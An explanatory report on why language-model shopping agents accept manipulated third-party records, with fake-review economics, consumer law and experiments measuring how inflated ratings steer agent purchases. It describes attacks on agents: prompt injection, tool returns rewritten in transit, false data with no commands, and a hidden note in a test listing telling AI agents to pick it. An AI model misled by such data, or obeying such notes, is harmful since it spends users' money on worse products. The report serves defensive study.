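# Trust in third-party data feeds: why language models accept manipulated records and how retrieval pipelines could verify them

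## How a third-party record reaches a language model

A language model is a program that generates text from patterns it learned in training. People now use these models to look things up and buy things, but the training data is too old for either task. A shopping assistant, for example, needs a product's current price and star rating. Other companies supply these figures in data feeds, which are streams or files of records. A record is a structured set of values about one thing, such as a product's price, rating and review count. Software usually collects records through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format in which one program requests data from another.

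The model usually cannot independently check whether a record is true. An inflated product rating arrives in the same form and over the same connection as an accurate one, and the model may recommend the product, or even buy it, because of that rating.

### Training, context and retrieval

Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for users of the company's Claude models, divides what a model knows into what is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and what is in the current context. Parametric knowledge, which is whatever the model can answer from its weights alone, probably covers what an air fryer does and roughly what one costs, but it cannot cover what a particular shop charges today.

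The context window is all the text the model can refer to while it generates a response. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory, and in the company's current models it holds up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words). It includes the user's question, the developer's instructions and any data that tools return.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching outside documents or data and putting them in a model's context window so that the model can draw on them. The software that fetches and prepares this material and adds it to the context is called the retrieval pipeline. In *Attacks by Content*, a position paper on the security of AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks), Schlichtkrull (2025) explains that retrieval lets a model reason with information beyond its weights, makes it less prone to inventing facts and makes its answers easier to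 interpret. All three benefits depend on the retrieved material being sound.

### One request for an air fryer

Suppose a user asks a shopping assistant for a good air fryer under $100. The developer has given the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it accepts. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the next five steps. The application sends the model the user's request and the list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs. The application runs the corresponding code. It then sends the output back to the model. The model writes its answer or makes another call. The model receives the tool's description and the tool return, which is the data that comes back. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never sees the tool's code or runs anything itself.

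Shopify's *Global Catalog MCP* documents an existing product search tool of this kind, which lets agents search the products of all the merchants on Shopify's e-commerce platform. The agent calls a function named search_catalog with a text query and optional filters, such as a maximum price, a shipping address, a minimum star rating or a minimum number of reviews. The function returns a list of products in JSON, a plain-text format made of labelled values.

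Now take a fictional product. A five-litre air fryer has 310 genuine reviews, which average 4.1 stars. The feed gives it 4.9 stars from 9,800 reviews. Cut down to the fields that matter, the tool return looks like this:

```json
{
  "title": "Air Fryer, 5 litre",
  "price": {"amount": 8999, "currency": "USD"},
  "availability": {"available": true},
  "seller": {"name": "Example Kitchen"},
  "rating": {"value": 4.9, "scale_max": 5, "count": 9800}
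}
```

The false rating may already have helped the fryer get into the search results before the model reads any of this. Shopify's sample request is limited to products with at least 4.5 stars from at least ten reviews, so the fryer would not have appeared with its true rating of 4.1.

The model receives a short string of characters. Shopify's tool implements the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shared specification for shopping by software, and uses its field names. UCP's *Catalog Capability* gives a rating four fields: the average, the bottom and top of the scale, and the number of reviews. It has no field for who collected the reviews, when they came in, how many of the reviewers bought the product, or what the average was last month. Someone at the marketplace could check the purchase logs and the reviewers' accounts, and might notice that 9,000 of the reviews appeared in one week.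 The model can't do this because none of that information is in its context window.

*How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) formally describes an agent that can test a tool's output for internal consistency and express doubt, but has no second channel through which to verify anything. This slightly overstates the limits of real assistants, many of which can also search the web. It does fit the common case where one tool supplies the rating and the model answers without checking elsewhere.

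The message format also has no warning that a record may be false. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists what a tool return contains: an identifier that ties it to the call, the content, and an optional error flag. Developers set the flag when the tool fails to run, for instance because a weather service is down, so they would not set it for a search that runs normally but returns a false 4.9 rating.

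### Where a value can become false

Several parties and programs handle the rating before the model does, and any of them can get it wrong.

A record starts with the seller, who writes much of the listing. Some of what sellers write is nearly impossible to check. For example, Shopify's records can include a list price, the higher price that a shop shows crossed out, if the merchant provides it and it is higher than the current price. Neither condition requires that anyone ever paid it. Some listings are entirely false. Schlichtkrull cites press reports of fake eBay listings, posted during a graphics card shortage, that warned human readers away and were meant to catch automated buyers.

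The platform that hosts the reviews then calculates the average rating and counts the reviews. It may include paid reviews. It may also make mistakes, such as carrying over reviews of last year's version of a product to this year's.

An aggregator gathers records from many shops into one feed and adds errors of its own. Shopify groups offers from different merchants under a single product identifier, so a bad match could attach one fryer's details to another. Shopify also generates or enriches some fields itself, including the description, the technical specifications and the label "new" or "secondhand". It warns developers that these fields may vary in accuracy and marks them "Inferred" in its reference documentation, but the sample records carry no such mark. Unless the developer passes the warning on, nothing in the model's input shows that an inferred specification may be less reliable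 than a price.

Next the record crosses a network. Zhan and colleagues coin the term "Man-in-the-Tool" for an attacker who changes what tools return without touching the model's weights or instructions. Their test software intercepts each tool's response and rewrites it before the agent gets it. They rate the attack most feasible where agents pick third-party tools from their published descriptions or where a retrieval system accepts material from users, and less feasible where an agent runs in isolation and can reach only predetermined APIs. For an assistant with one fixed connection to a large marketplace, manipulation at the seller's end therefore seems the greater risk.

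Software often keeps a copy of a record, called a cache, to avoid fetching it again, and that copy can become out of date. Under UCP, developers should not reuse catalog responses in a later session without re-validating them, and checkout is the authority on terms such as price. Buyers therefore see the correct price before they pay, even if the cached one was stale. But no step at checkout recalculates the star rating, so a rating that was wrong in the search results is still wrong when the order goes through.

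The last step is the code that formats the tool return for the model, where mistakes are easy to make. The price in the record above is 8999 because UCP counts in cents, so a developer who forgets to convert it would present an $89.99 air fryer as costing $8,999. Clients, the programs that pass tool returns on to models, also differ in which parts they forward. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool return data as a block of text and as a structured object. It recommends but doesn't require that the text repeat the object's contents. *Structured Content vs Content*, a June 2026 survey of the source code of nineteen open-source clients, found that ten forward only the text. Four prefer the structured object and drop the text, four forward both, and one forwards the text but uses the object if the text is empty. If a server's text and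 object differed, two assistants could receive different ratings from the same response. One client, crewAI, forwards only the first text item, so a caveat in the second would not reach the model.

Third-party records are often false without anyone meaning to mislead. Schlichtkrull ranks false documents by intent, from rumours that nobody designed to deceive up to "botbait", which people write specifically to fool AI agents. The same false 4.9 rating can appear because somebody bought it, the platform miscounted or a cache went stale. A defence designed only to detect attacks will therefore miss many false values.

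### Issuer, alteration, truth

People who propose to "verify" a feed may mean checking who issued a record, whether anyone altered it on the way, or whether it is true. A record can pass one of these checks and fail the others.

Suppose the marketplace did issue the air fryer's record and the record reached the model unchanged, but the rating is still false. Now suppose an anonymous website copies the product page by hand and gives 4.1 stars from 310 reviews. Those figures are correct, even though nobody can say who runs the site or whether the figures changed along the way.

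Digital signatures can help establish who issued a record and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether its contents are true. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), a specification for signed digital claims from the web's standards body, states that "Verifiability of a credential does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein."

MCP lets a tool publish a schema, which describes the fields it will return and their types, and advises clients to check each structured result against it. This basic check catches a rating that arrives as a word or a record with no price. It can't answer any of the three questions, because the manipulated figures, 4.9 and 9,800, have the right types and pass just as the true ones would.

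A record that gives the fryer 9,800 reviews and a 4.9 average could mislead a buyer equally in two ways. The marketplace may really hold 9,800 reviews with that average, most of them fake, so the record matches its database but misrepresents what buyers thought of the fryer. Or there may be only 310 reviews, and someone typed in a better number. The two cases need different checks. Comparing the feed with the marketplace's own page would expose the typed-in number but not the fake reviews, because the page would show the same figures as the feed.

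### False data and hidden instructions

Security research on language models has focused mostly on a different problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker slips a command into the model's input. For example, a web page might contain an instruction for any visiting agent to transfer money. Schlichtkrull classifies attacks by whether the user types them (direct) or the model finds them in retrieved material (indirect), and by whether they work through instructions or data.

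| | Direct (the user types it) | Indirect (the model retrieves it) |
|---|---|---|
| **Instructions** | Classic prompt injection: a user orders the model to play a character without rules | Indirect prompt injection: a document contains a command to send bitcoin |
| **Data** | Persuasive prompts: a user wraps a forbidden request in a story about a grandmother | Attack by content: a page falsely promises free flights for life in return for a bitcoin payment |

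An attack by content misleads the model with false data and contains no hidden instructions. Schlichtkrull illustrates the difference with two versions of an advertisement for a £100 airline ticket. One includes an instruction for the agent to ignore competitors, even cheaper ones. The other includes only a claim that the seller will refund 90% of the price after three days, which does harm only if the seller is lying.

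Defences against prompt injection train the model to ignore commands in retrieved data or, as *Voluntary Servitude* (2026) notes, read its internal activations for signs of an injection. A false refund policy contains no command, so these defences have nothing to detect. Schlichtkrull adds that they were never meant for attacks that don't change the flow of data. In the air fryer example, the assistant searches, compares the results and recommends a fryer, just as the user asked.

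Schlichtkrull doubts that a better filter could learn to recognise lies, since true and false claims generally look alike on the surface and even human experts do no better than chance at detecting malicious intent from wording alone. He proposes that agents fact-check what they retrieve, and reports an experiment in which this helped. His bitcoin example may be easy to spot, because an offer of free flights for life reads like a scam and a cautious model might well refuse it on style. The air fryer's record is harder to judge because it contains only a title and some numbers. An excellent fryer could have honestly earned 4.9 stars from 9,800 buyers, and its rating field would be identical, so a filter that reads only the record could not block one and pass the other.

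## How ratings and review counts are made, and how they are inflated

In the simplest case, a star rating is the average number of stars that reviewers gave a product. The air fryer's 310 genuine reviews total 1,271 stars, for an average of 4.1. But the site may count ratings that have no text, pool the reviews of a black fryer and a white one, leave out reviews that look fake, or give recent reviews more weight.

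### Who fills in the figures

Shops that want ChatGPT to show their products can send OpenAI a file with a row for each item. OpenAI's *Product feed schema* defines the fields in each row. Some are required, such as the title, price and availability. The shop can also fill in two optional fields about a product's reviews: `review_count`, a whole number, and `star_rating`, an average between 0 and 5 to two decimal places.

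OpenAI requires a product's rating and review count to describe the same set of reviews, excluding reviews of the shop itself. If a product page pools reviews across sizes or colours, the shop should enter the pooled figures for every size and colour, without adding them together again. This would prevent some honest mistakes if shops followed it.

It is less clear what OpenAI validates. It rejects a row if the availability is missing or unrecognised, but it warns that its format guidance is "not a guarantee that every invalid value will be rejected", so even an impossible rating of 7 might get through. The schema doesn't mention checking the rating or the count against actual reviews, though OpenAI may do so without documenting it.

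The feed used to let shops submit more evidence for their ratings. Lengow's *ChatGPT* (2026), a July notice to shops that use the company's feed software, lists `raw_review_data` among the fields OpenAI had removed, and the current schema excludes individual reviews. A dishonest shop could have invented those reviews too, but it would have needed thousands of them, and a program could have recalculated the average rating from them.

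Google keeps reviews outside its product feed, while ChatGPT lets shops put review figures in the feed, according to Search Engine Land's *Optimizing for ChatGPT Shopping*, which describes an earlier version of OpenAI's schema. John Morabito, who wrote the article, didn't know how much weight OpenAI gives these figures. Schema.org markup, labels that websites add to their pages for search engines to read, is closer to OpenAI's approach because a shop can write an average rating and a review count into the code of its own product page.

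### Faking reviews and editing the number

A seller can inflate a rating by changing the reviews behind it or by changing the number itself. A shop that fills in its own feed can simply type 4.9 instead of 4.1. On a marketplace such as Amazon, which calculates the average itself, a seller has to manipulate the reviews.

Simple algebra gives the number of fake reviews this takes. Suppose a product has n reviews with an average of m, and the seller wants an average of t. The existing reviews add up to mn stars. Each five-star fake adds five stars and one review, so after k fakes the average is

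(mn + 5k) / (n + k)

Setting this equal to t and solving for k gives

k = n(t − m) / (5 − t)

For the air fryer, n is 310 and m is 4.1.

| Target average | Five-star fakes needed | Total reviews afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 248 | 558 |
| 4.7 | 620 | 930 |
| 4.8 | 1,085 | 1,395 |
| 4.9 | 2,480 | 2,790 |

The number of fake reviews needed rises steeply near the top because 5 − t gets very small. Going from 4.8 to 4.9 takes 1,395 more fakes, which is more than it takes to go from 4.1 to 4.8. If a site rounds ratings to one decimal place, an average of 4.85 appears as 4.9, so 1,550 fakes are enough. Fewer fakes are also needed when a product has few existing reviews. One with 45 reviews averaging 4.3 needs just 18 fakes to reach 4.5.

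Even the full 2,480 fakes would bring the fryer to only 2,790 reviews, but the feed lists 9,800, which leaves 7,010 unexplained. The seller may have bought many more reviews than the rating required in order to look popular. In that case, some of them probably had fewer than five stars, since 9,490 five-star fakes would have raised the average to 4.97. The marketplace may also have attached another product's reviews to this one. Or someone may have typed in the number, which is by far the cheapest method.

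Sellers can also hide bad reviews. Removing r one-star reviews raises the average to t when r = n(t − m)/(t − 1). If at least 36 of the fryer's 310 reviews gave it one star, hiding 36 of them would lift the average to 4.5, as much as adding 248 fakes, and every remaining review would be genuine. Fashion Nova, an online clothing retailer, allegedly blocked negative reviews, and in January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025) sent its customers nearly $2.4 million in refunds.

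### The market for fake reviews

In *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio observed sellers buying fake reviews, whereas most researchers have had to guess which reviews are fake. Their research assistants joined private Facebook groups and, over nine months, recorded about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers were asking for reviews.

In the usual deal, a group member buys the product on Amazon, posts a five-star review and gets the money back through PayPal. For about 15% of the products, the seller also paid a commission, $6.24 on average. Sellers tell the reviewer what to search for instead of posting a link to the product, which Amazon might notice. Because the reviewer did buy the product, Amazon marks the review as a verified purchase, so a filter that keeps only verified purchases would let it through. The main cost to the seller is the product itself.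 To go from 310 to 9,800 reviews this way, the fryer's seller would have to give away 9,490 air fryers.

When sellers began recruiting fake reviewers, the average rating of a product's new reviews rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars at its peak, and the number of new reviews each week nearly doubled. Sales rose from about 16 units a week to about 20. The products also moved up in Amazon's search results and stayed there for weeks. These figures don't isolate the effect of the fake reviews, because many sellers also cut their prices and advertised more during this period, and the reviewers' own purchases count as sales.

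Amazon deleted many more reviews than usual in mid-March 2020, which made a better estimate possible. Sellers who had bought reviews just before or during the purge got little or no benefit from them, so they could be compared with sellers who had also chosen to buy reviews but did so at other times. He et al. compared the two groups' products and estimated that fake reviews had an effect of about 16% on sales rank, Amazon's ordering of products by how well they sell.

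Buyers of products promoted with fake reviews seem to have received worse products than they expected. In the eight weeks after sellers stopped recruiting fake reviewers, average ratings fell from 4.4 to 4.1 and the share of one-star reviews rose sharply. This is evidence against economic theories that predict good sellers will use fake reviews to get new products noticed, which might do little harm.

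Amazon removes many of these reviews, but slowly. It eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews of products in the sample, compared with 23% for competing products whose sellers the team hadn't seen buying reviews. Half the deletions came more than 53 days after the review appeared, and most recruiting campaigns lasted less than a month. A data feed that copies a marketplace's ratings could therefore carry an inflated average for the whole campaign and some weeks after it.

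Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024), in *Misinformation and Mistrust*, estimate that purchased reviews on Amazon cause buyers a net loss of about $0.24, or 1% of the median purchase price. They used an economic model of the marketplace, built from data on about 1,500 products with purchased reviews and their close competitors. An earlier online experiment by Akesson and co-authors, which the paper cites, found a much larger loss of 12 cents for every dollar spent.

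The experiment measured only the direct effect of misinformation, which leads people to buy worse products, while Gandhi and colleagues also included two effects that reduce the harm. Honest sellers lower their prices to compete, by $0.06 at the median, and shoppers who know that fake reviews exist trust all ratings a little less, so the fakes mislead them less. In the model, misinformation does much more harm without this mistrust. The 1% figure therefore applies to sceptical human shoppers, and it would be too low for any buyer, human or software, that takes ratings at face value.

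Shoppers are generally sceptical of reviews but poor at picking out the fakes. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*, which summarises a 2025 version of the study, reports that letting people read the reviews didn't make them more accurate. They distrusted five-star ratings, which are a poor sign of manipulation, and paid little attention to the number of reviews, although a high count is one of the best signs of a credible rating. A high count is probably a good sign on Amazon because somebody has to post every review there, but a shop that fills in its own feed can enter a high count as easily as a high average.

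Buyers also can't rely on marketplaces to correct the figures. According to the same summary, fake reviews increased unit sales by 27.2% for the sellers who bought them and reduced honest sellers' unit sales by 4.4%, but the marketplace earns money from both groups. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that Amazon would lose a little revenue if it removed all fake reviews, and more if it did so without telling shoppers, because they would continue to distrust the ratings.

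The Facebook data dates from 2019 and 2020, but the trade continues. *Five Stars Only*, a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project (Osborne, 2026), describes sellers who offer free products or commissions for five-star reviews on Amazon and Google Maps, often through Facebook. Specialised websites run similar operations with paid individuals or bots.

### Inflation beyond star ratings

Some firms now write fake reviews for AI assistants to find. On 15 March 2026, China Central Television's annual consumer rights programme exposed the business of influencing what AI systems recommend, which its practitioners call generative engine optimization (GEO). According to press coverage described in *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026), these firms posted fake reviews online and could get a made-up brand into the top recommendations of mainstream Chinese assistants within hours.

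Unlike the trade on Facebook, this one didn't require the firms to buy a product or raise an average rating, because an assistant that searches the web also reads forums, question-and-answer sites and blogs, where almost anyone can post. Luo and Chen collected the top ten search results for queries about 225 products, mostly in Chinese. The first result was one of these pages for 52% of queries, and 74% had at least one in the top three. All twelve models they tested recommended invented brands at least sometimes. An assistant that searched the web for a second opinion on the air fryer might find only more material from the seller.

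Social media counts are even easier to inflate than ratings, because each fake account adds one follower and there is no average to lift. The FTC's rule on reviews also covers what it calls fake indicators of social media influence. It lists followers, views, likes, shares and comments, and treats them as fake if they come from bots or hijacked accounts. The list is open-ended, but it doesn't mention the stars that programmers give software projects on GitHub. An AI agent choosing between two software packages might rely on those stars much as a shopping assistant relies on ratings.

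### What the law forbids

In the United States, the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), in effect since 21 October 2024, forbids businesses from writing or selling reviews by people who don't exist, never used the product or had a different experience from the one described. Businesses also can't buy such reviews if they know or should know that they are fake, offer rewards on the condition that a review is positive or negative, or present the reviews on their site as complete while hiding the bad ones. A star rating with no text counts as a review. Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation.

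The rule is much less strict for websites that only host reviews. According to guidance from FTC staff, such a site isn't liable for fake reviews that it neither wrote nor bought, even if it combines them into a star rating, and it has no duty to investigate them. An aggregator could therefore pass on a rating based on many fake reviews without breaking the rule.

The rule also has no provision about sellers who enter a false average or count in a feed. A court might treat 9,490 invented ratings as fake reviews, and the FTC Act's general ban on deceptive practices would probably apply even if it did not. FTC staff say a company may also break the Act if reviews by its own employees materially raise the average rating, even if every such review discloses the connection, because consumers might see only the star rating. A model that reads a feed like OpenAI's receives only the star rating and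 the count, without the disclosures.

Since April 2025, the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake reviews, paid reviews without a clear label, hiding negative reviews, and star ratings that give an inaccurate picture. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover without going to court, according to the CMA's *Fake and misleading reviews*. Mondaq's *CMA Steps Up Enforcement On Fake And Misleading Reviews* notes that businesses that host reviews must also take reasonable and proportionate steps to keep fake ones off their platforms.

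EU law also requires more of sites that host reviews than the American rule does. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, as amended in 2019, forbids traders to post or commission false reviews, or to misrepresent reviews, to promote a product. A trader that shows reviews must tell consumers whether and how it makes sure reviewers bought or used the product. It can't claim that they did unless it has taken reasonable steps to check.

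By December 2025 the FTC had alleged a breach of its rule in only one case, according to DLA Piper (2025). That month it sent warning letters to ten companies (FTC, *2025 Fake Review Warning Template*, 2025). It also cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service it had accused of letting subscribers generate false reviews. The agency concluded that its complaint had failed to meet the legal requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation, according to Retail Consumer Products Law's *FTC updates December 22 26 2025* (2026).

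The FTC was more active in 2026. In April it accused TruHeight, which sells supplements that supposedly make children taller, of publishing several thousand five-star reviews written by its employees and using bots with fake profiles to comment on its Facebook and Instagram pages. The final order imposed a $4 million judgment but suspends the rest once the company and its owners pay $750,000, because they couldn't afford the full amount. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) describes a suit the government filed in May against Premium Home Service over fake five-star reviews of repair businesses that didn't exist. In November Newsroom America reported that the fashion retailer SHEIN would pay $100 million to settle FTC claims that it suppressed negative reviews, as well as claims about shipping and supply chains.

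In Britain, the CMA reviewed more than 100 businesses' websites in 2025 and found that over half might be breaking the law. It wrote to 54 firms, and 90% made changes. In March 2026 it opened five investigations. In one, it is examining whether the rating system of Just Eat, a food delivery platform, inflated the scores of certain restaurants and grocers. In another, it is examining whether Autotrader, a car sales site, left out one-star reviews that its review provider, Feefo, had moderated. In October, Cochrane (2026) reported in *Direct consumer enforcement* that all the review investigations were still in progress.

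These laws also affect companies that run shopping agents. In November 2026, when Meta launched its personal AI agent Muse in the UK, the CMA (2026) said that consumer law applies to such products and that what consumers are told when they buy something must not mislead them. Cochrane, who heads the CMA's consumer protection work, expects businesses that deploy AI to be accountable to consumers. A company whose agent repeats a false 4.9 rating may therefore be held responsible, even if the rating came from a third-party feed.

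## What inflated figures do to the choices of shopping agents

The harm a false 4.9 rating does depends on how much weight the buyer gives it. Researchers can measure that weight directly in a language model by showing it the same products thousands of times with different figures and counting how often it buys each one.

### What a tenth of a star is worth

Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop called ACES (Agentic e-CommercE Simulator). An agent sees a page of eight real products of one kind, such as toothpastes or office lamps, and picks one to buy. On each trial, the software randomly changes the products' positions, prices, ratings and review counts, and adds tags such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick". This randomization lets the researchers separate the effect of a rating from the quality of the product.

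They analysed the choices with a conditional logit model, a standard tool in economics for choices among several options. It gives every product a score, called its utility:

utility = position effect + tag effects + a × ln(price) + b × rating + c × ln(number of reviews) + product effect + random term

The product effect covers whatever stayed the same from trial to trial, such as the brand. The natural logarithm, ln, means that each doubling of the review count adds the same amount to the score, whether it goes from 50 to 100 or from 5,000 to 10,000. If V is a product's utility without the random term, the probability that the agent buys product j is

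P(j) = exp(V_j) / (exp(V_1) + exp(V_2) + … + exp(V_8))

The team estimated the coefficients a, b and c from almost 4,000 choices by each of three models released in 2025.

| Coefficient | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating (b) | 4.913 | 8.300 | 5.388 |
| ln(number of reviews) (c) | 0.415 | 0.739 | 0.501 |
| ln(price) (a) | −1.623 | −1.612 | −2.190 |

Suppose all eight products are equally attractive, so each has a 12.5% chance of being selected, or odds of 1 to 7. One seller then raises its product's rating by 0.2 and doubles the review count. For Claude Sonnet 4, the product's utility rises by 0.2 × 4.913 + 0.415 × ln 2, or about 1.27. This multiplies its odds by e^1.27, or about 3.6, and raises its chance from 12.5% to 34%. The odds are multiplied by 4.2 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 8.8 with GPT-4.1, which raises the chance to 37% and 56% respectively.

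Most of that comes from the rating, which a seller who fills in its own feed can easily raise. For all three models, an extra 0.1 stars has about the same effect as tripling the number of reviews. It also offsets a price increase of 28% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 35% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 67% with GPT-4.1.

The experiment varied figures around those of real listings, so applying the formula to the air fryer's full jump, from 4.1 stars and 310 reviews to 4.9 stars and 9,800, extrapolates far beyond the data. The formula would put the odds about 210 times as high with Claude Sonnet 4 and almost 10,000 times as high with GPT-4.1. These estimates assume that every further tenth of a star keeps its full effect, but the experiment can't show whether it does or whether a model responds differently once a listing looks odd.

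Because the agents in the main experiments looked at a picture of a web page rather than a data feed, the researchers repeated the experiments with plain JSON records. The fields in these records, such as "rating" and "num_reviews", closely resemble those in the air fryer's record. The main patterns held. The agents still favoured certain positions in the list, and telling them to ignore position did little to change that.

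In a simpler test, all eight listings were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher. GPT-4o, an older model, failed to pick the better-rated one 72% of the time. GPT-4.1 failed 15% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash never did. This sensitivity to small differences is an improvement if the ratings are honest, but it also makes a model easier to steer with a rating inflated by as little as 0.1.

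The coefficients probably don't fit today's models exactly. When Besbes and colleagues extended the study to models from late 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, they again found that the models preferred cheaper, better-rated and more-reviewed products. But the strength of these preferences differs sharply between models, and an update can change which products a model buys even when the catalogue stays the same.

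### Agents compared with people

Human shoppers respond to ratings too, so it matters whether agents respond more. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared agents with humans using software called ABxLab. It intercepts a web page and rewrites it before the agent reads it, much as the "Man-in-the-Tool" attacker of Zhan and colleagues rewrites a tool's response. ABxLab can change a price or a rating, or add a nudge, which is a persuasive phrase such as a claim that the product is popular.

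The team ran more than 80,000 experiments with 17 models on a realistic shopping site. In some, they gave the competing products the same rating, or the same rating and price, to isolate the effect of the remaining cues. Product order, ratings, prices and nudges all shifted the agents' choices substantially. The agents seemed to follow simple rules, and they treated a stated preference, such as a tight budget, almost as a hard constraint. Human participants were far less sensitive to each of these changes.

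A person who ignores differences in ratings may end up with a worse air fryer when the ratings are honest, but has some protection when they are false. Gandhi and colleagues' estimate of a 1% loss from fake reviews applies to sceptical human shoppers. ABxLab supports the suspicion that agents would lose more, although it measured changes in what the agents chose and not what those changes cost.

### False claims in a description

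Sellers can also use words to claim that they are popular. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market that Microsoft built, where AI agents act for both customers and businesses. A customer's agent receives a request for particular dishes and amenities, such as live music, or for particular services from a contractor. It searches, exchanges messages with the businesses' agents, receives offers and pays for one.

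The researchers let some businesses lie in their descriptions. One version of a Mexican restaurant's description had fake credentials, including a Michelin Guide listing and a nomination for a James Beard Award, an American restaurant prize. Another had fake signs of popularity (social proof), with claims of more than 50,000 satisfied customers and the top rating in the city.

The stronger models mostly resisted manipulation. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash typically averaged less than one payment, out of a possible three, to the business that lied, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was virtually unaffected. GPT-4o was vulnerable, as were two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, which paid dishonest businesses more when those businesses displayed fake credentials or social proof.

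ABxLab's agents responded to similar claims, so the two results seem to conflict. The different tasks probably explain this. In ABxLab's nudge tests, the products could be otherwise identical, and a claim of popularity was enough to decide the choice. Bansal and colleagues told their agents to find the cheapest business that met every requirement, and the agents could ask about menus and prices. A Michelin listing doesn't help a customer who wants flautas and outdoor seating at the lowest price. A model may also recognise a boast in capital letters as advertising and still trust a 4.9 in a rating field, though neither experiment compared the two.

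The order in which offers arrived influenced the agents' choices more than any of the false claims did. The agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever took the third, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. An agent that buys before comparing offers has little chance to notice that one looks wrong.

### An obvious fake among ten listings

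On 14 and 15 November 2026, Slobodan Manić of the online publication No Hacks ran nine models through 6,156 simulated Christmas shopping trips. Search Engine Journal republished the account. This test is closer to the air fryer case than the others are, because it used the format Shopify uses to send product data to shopping agents, and one of the six presents was an air fryer.

For each present, Manić wrote ten made-up listings, identical apart from one feature each. One had a higher rating, 4.9 stars. Others had more reviews, a genuinely lower price, a crossed-out "was" price, an award or a full refund. One was more detailed, one was a pricier upgrade, and one contained a note, hidden from people, that told AI agents to choose it. The tenth was the fake deal, with a 5.0 rating, tens of thousands of reviews and a price 75% to 80% below the usual one. The fake scented candle cost $6 and had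 39,000 reviews, next to candles at $24 to $40. The model could search the listings, ask the shopper a question, or buy.

The fake was on the shelf for 3,240 of the trips, and the models bought it on 1,202 of them, or 37%.

| Model | Company | Bought the fake |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | Anthropic | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 16% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 22% |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 39% |
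| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Google | 42% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | OpenAI | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet | Anthropic | 57% |
| Claude Haiku | Anthropic | 60% |

Each company's top model did best, but price is a poor guide below that level, since the middle models from Google and OpenAI bought the fake more often than the cheap, fast ones. Differences between developers don't explain much either, since Anthropic made the only model that never bought the fake and the two that bought it most. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты покупают поддельные скидки в 37% случаев* (2026), gives the versions of two of these Anthropic models as Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Manić doesn't know why Opus avoided the fake in all 360 attempts but guesses that Anthropic trained it to look for this sort of thing.

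How often the models bought the fake depended heavily on what the shopper asked for. They bought it 19% of the time when the shopper stated no preference, 40% when the shopper wanted the very best present, and 53% when the shopper wanted the best value. These are ordinary requests. Someone who asks for a good air fryer under $100, for example, is asking for something close to the best value.

A listing's position also affected whether the models bought it. Manić shuffled the listings on every trip, and the models bought the fake 65% of the time when it came first and 34% of the time when it came anywhere else. The order in a real catalogue isn't random. Manić had found in October that Shopify's catalogue ranks products with more reviews higher, so an inflated count could help a listing twice, by moving it up the list and by making the model more likely to choose it at any position.

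The models wrote 315 times that a deal looked suspicious, and in 137 of those cases (43%) they bought the fake anyway. That is slightly more than the overall rate, so models that wrote down a doubt were no less likely to buy. There may have been more doubts, since some of the models don't show their reasoning. Claude Sonnet considered that the price of a fake air fryer from an invented shop called Rushbeck might be a trap, but wrote that "nothing in the data points to that" and bought it. Sonnet was right about the data, because a record has no field that would reveal a trap.

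Any of these models could have asked the shopper. Across the 315 doubts they asked ten questions, all about the size of the slippers.

The command in the hidden note, by contrast, almost never worked. The nine models chose the listing with the note 14 times in 6,156 trips, and all 14 purchases came from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Eight of the nine models regularly acted on false figures that came with no command.

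### How much of the 37% is due to the rating

The fake combined a perfect rating, an enormous review count and a very low price, and the test can't show how much each contributed to the 37%. The price may well have accounted for most of it. By the ACES formula, cutting a price to a fifth multiplies the odds of selection by about 14 with Claude Sonnet 4, while going from 4.9 to 5.0 stars multiplies them by only 1.6. Applying the formula to such a large price cut is also an extrapolation, so the comparison is rough. The jump to 53% when the shopper asked for the best value also suggests that the price was the main factor.

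But the price also gave the fake away, since Sonnet doubted Rushbeck's price, not its rating. The fictional air fryer in the feed costs $89.99, an ordinary price, so a model has much less reason to distrust it than a $6 candle.

Manić's remaining 2,916 trips are more informative about that kind of record. When the fake was not on offer, the models bought the listing with 4.9 stars 78% of the time, the one with a genuinely lower price 16% of the time, and the one with a full refund 4% of the time. They chose the award 25 times and the crossed-out price once, which leaves at most about 2% for the listing whose only advantage was more reviews. The figures in these listings were as fictional as the fake's, and a seller who had simply typed in 4.9 would have done just as well. Opus's perfect score therefore shows that it can avoid a glaring fake, but it is little evidence of how Opus would treat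 an inflated rating that looks normal.

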